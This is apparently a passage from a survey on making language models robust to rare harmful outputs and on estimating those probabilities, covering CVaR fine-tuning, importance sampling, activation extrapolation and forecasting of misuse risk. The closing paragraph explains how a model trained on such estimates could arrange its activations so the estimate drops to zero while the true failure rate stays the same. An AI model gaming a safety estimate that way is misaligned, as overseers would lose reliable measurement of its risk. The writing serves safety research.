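WARDEN's limit on relative entropy doesn't work as a scale of robustness. On Mistral-7B, the attack success rate was lowest at a limit of about 0.1 and rose again at higher limits. In the notation used for images, a limit of 0.1 corresponds to ρ = e^−0.1, or about 90%, which is close to a plain average. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues suspect that stronger reweighting concentrates training on too few prompts. They also tried fixing the strength of the reweighting in advance, which is the closest equivalent to choosing a tilt. Attacks succeeded against one such model 53.6% of the time, compared with 44.12% for CAPO without reweighting.

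### Training on the worst share of outputs

Another group of methods considers the model's random outputs instead of changing the prompts. Developers commonly fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model to write replies that score well on a reward based on people's preferences. The usual objective is the average reward, so many good replies can make up for a rare terrible one.

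*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the average over all replies with the average over a chosen share of the worst ones, called CVaR. Its experiments use GPT-2 and GPT-J, two small, older models.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) trains one model over a range of values for that share, called the risk level, and the user can adjust the level when running the model. At 100%, the objective is the ordinary average over all outcomes, and at lower levels it includes only the worst ones. The method is similar to the image classifier that takes its loss weight as an input, and it comes closest to training a language model at a chosen level between the average and the worst case.

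The risk level is a share of outcomes, though, and doesn't measure how often the model will write something harmful. As with CVaR training on images, the risk level also can't make up for failures missing from the training samples. If a harmful reply appears once in a million replies, a batch of 1,000 contains none 99.9% of the time.

None of these experiments trains a language model to a stated failure probability and then confirms that the model meets it. That would require a way to measure very low probabilities.

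### Estimating failures that nobody has observed

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested several ways to estimate such probabilities on transformers with one, two and four layers. They used a particular token in place of a harmful reply and estimated how often the model would rank it first as the next token. The prompts were random strings of tokens from eight distributions. To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion prompts from each distribution through each model. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model.

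Importance sampling draws prompts from a new distribution that makes the failure more common, then corrects the estimate for the change. Suppose failing prompts have a total probability of one in a million, and the new distribution makes each one 10,000 times as likely. About ten of 1,000 draws then fail. Each counts as 1/10,000 of a failure, so the estimate is 10/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in a million. One of the two versions Wu and Hilton tested uses the same kind of distribution as the adversary behind the tilted loss, with the target token's score in place of the loss.

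Unlike importance sampling, activation extrapolation doesn't have to find any failing prompts. Suppose a failure occurs only when two separate parts of the final activations are both extreme, and each part is extreme on one prompt in 1,000. If the parts are independent, the failure rate is one in a million. A sample of 1,000 prompts will probably contain no failure, but will typically contain one prompt with the first part extreme and another with the second. Combining every first part with every second part gives a million artificial activations, and about one of them fails.

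Importance sampling gave the better estimates in these experiments, and both approaches beat plain sampling. But Wu and Hilton note that searching for inputs must fail in some cases. For example, a model could compute a cryptographic hash, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that finding an input that gives a particular output is infeasible. That output's probability would still be easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

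Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found problems with both approaches. Importance sampling often finds no failing prompt for the rarest tokens, so its estimate is zero. Activation extrapolation tends to overestimate the probability of failure, because the parts it recombines are uncorrelated but not independent.

Their alternative breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event could be split into six stages, with a tenth of the remaining activations passing each one. Webb and colleagues used this technique on image classifiers. Parulekar and Liu apply it to a language model's activations, using gradients to guide the sampling. When overestimates and underestimates count about equally, their method does better than the older extrapolation method on the one-layer and four-layer models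 and nearly ties with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates count much more, the older method can do better because it tends to overestimate.

Jones and colleagues worked with much larger models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used the model's token probabilities to calculate how likely it is to write a particular harmful sentence in reply to a given query, even if the chance is only one in a billion. They did this for a few hundred queries and extrapolated from the ten highest values. In their forecasts, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, if the highest probability is about 10^−6 among 100 queries and 10^−5 among 1,000, each tenfold increase multiplies the exponent by 5/6. The forecast is therefore 10^−4.2 for 10,000 queries and 10^−3.5, or about one in 3,000, for 100,000.

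Forecasts made from 900 queries came within a factor of ten of the true risk at 90,000 queries in 86% of the misuse tests. But Jones and colleagues tested at most a thousandfold extrapolation and assumed that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. An attacker who adapts to the model would violate that assumption.

### Could a model train on the estimate?

Wu and Hilton propose, but don't test, using gradient descent to lower the estimated probability of a failure. With importance sampling, this would mean finding failing prompts and training on them, which is essentially adversarial training. With activation extrapolation, it could reduce failures that no search can find. Parulekar and Liu use their estimates only for evaluation, and Jones and colleagues use theirs for forecasting and for deciding how to divide computation between two models that search for failures.

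The errors that Parulekar and Liu found would matter more in training than in evaluation. If the estimate is zero, training can't lower it further, even if the true probability is one in a million. Training could also lower an estimate without making the model safer. In the example with two parts, the network could learn to make both parts extreme together on one prompt in a million, and neither part extreme on any other prompt. A sample of 1,000 prompts would then almost certainly include no extreme values, so the estimate would fall to zero while the true failure rate stayed the same.
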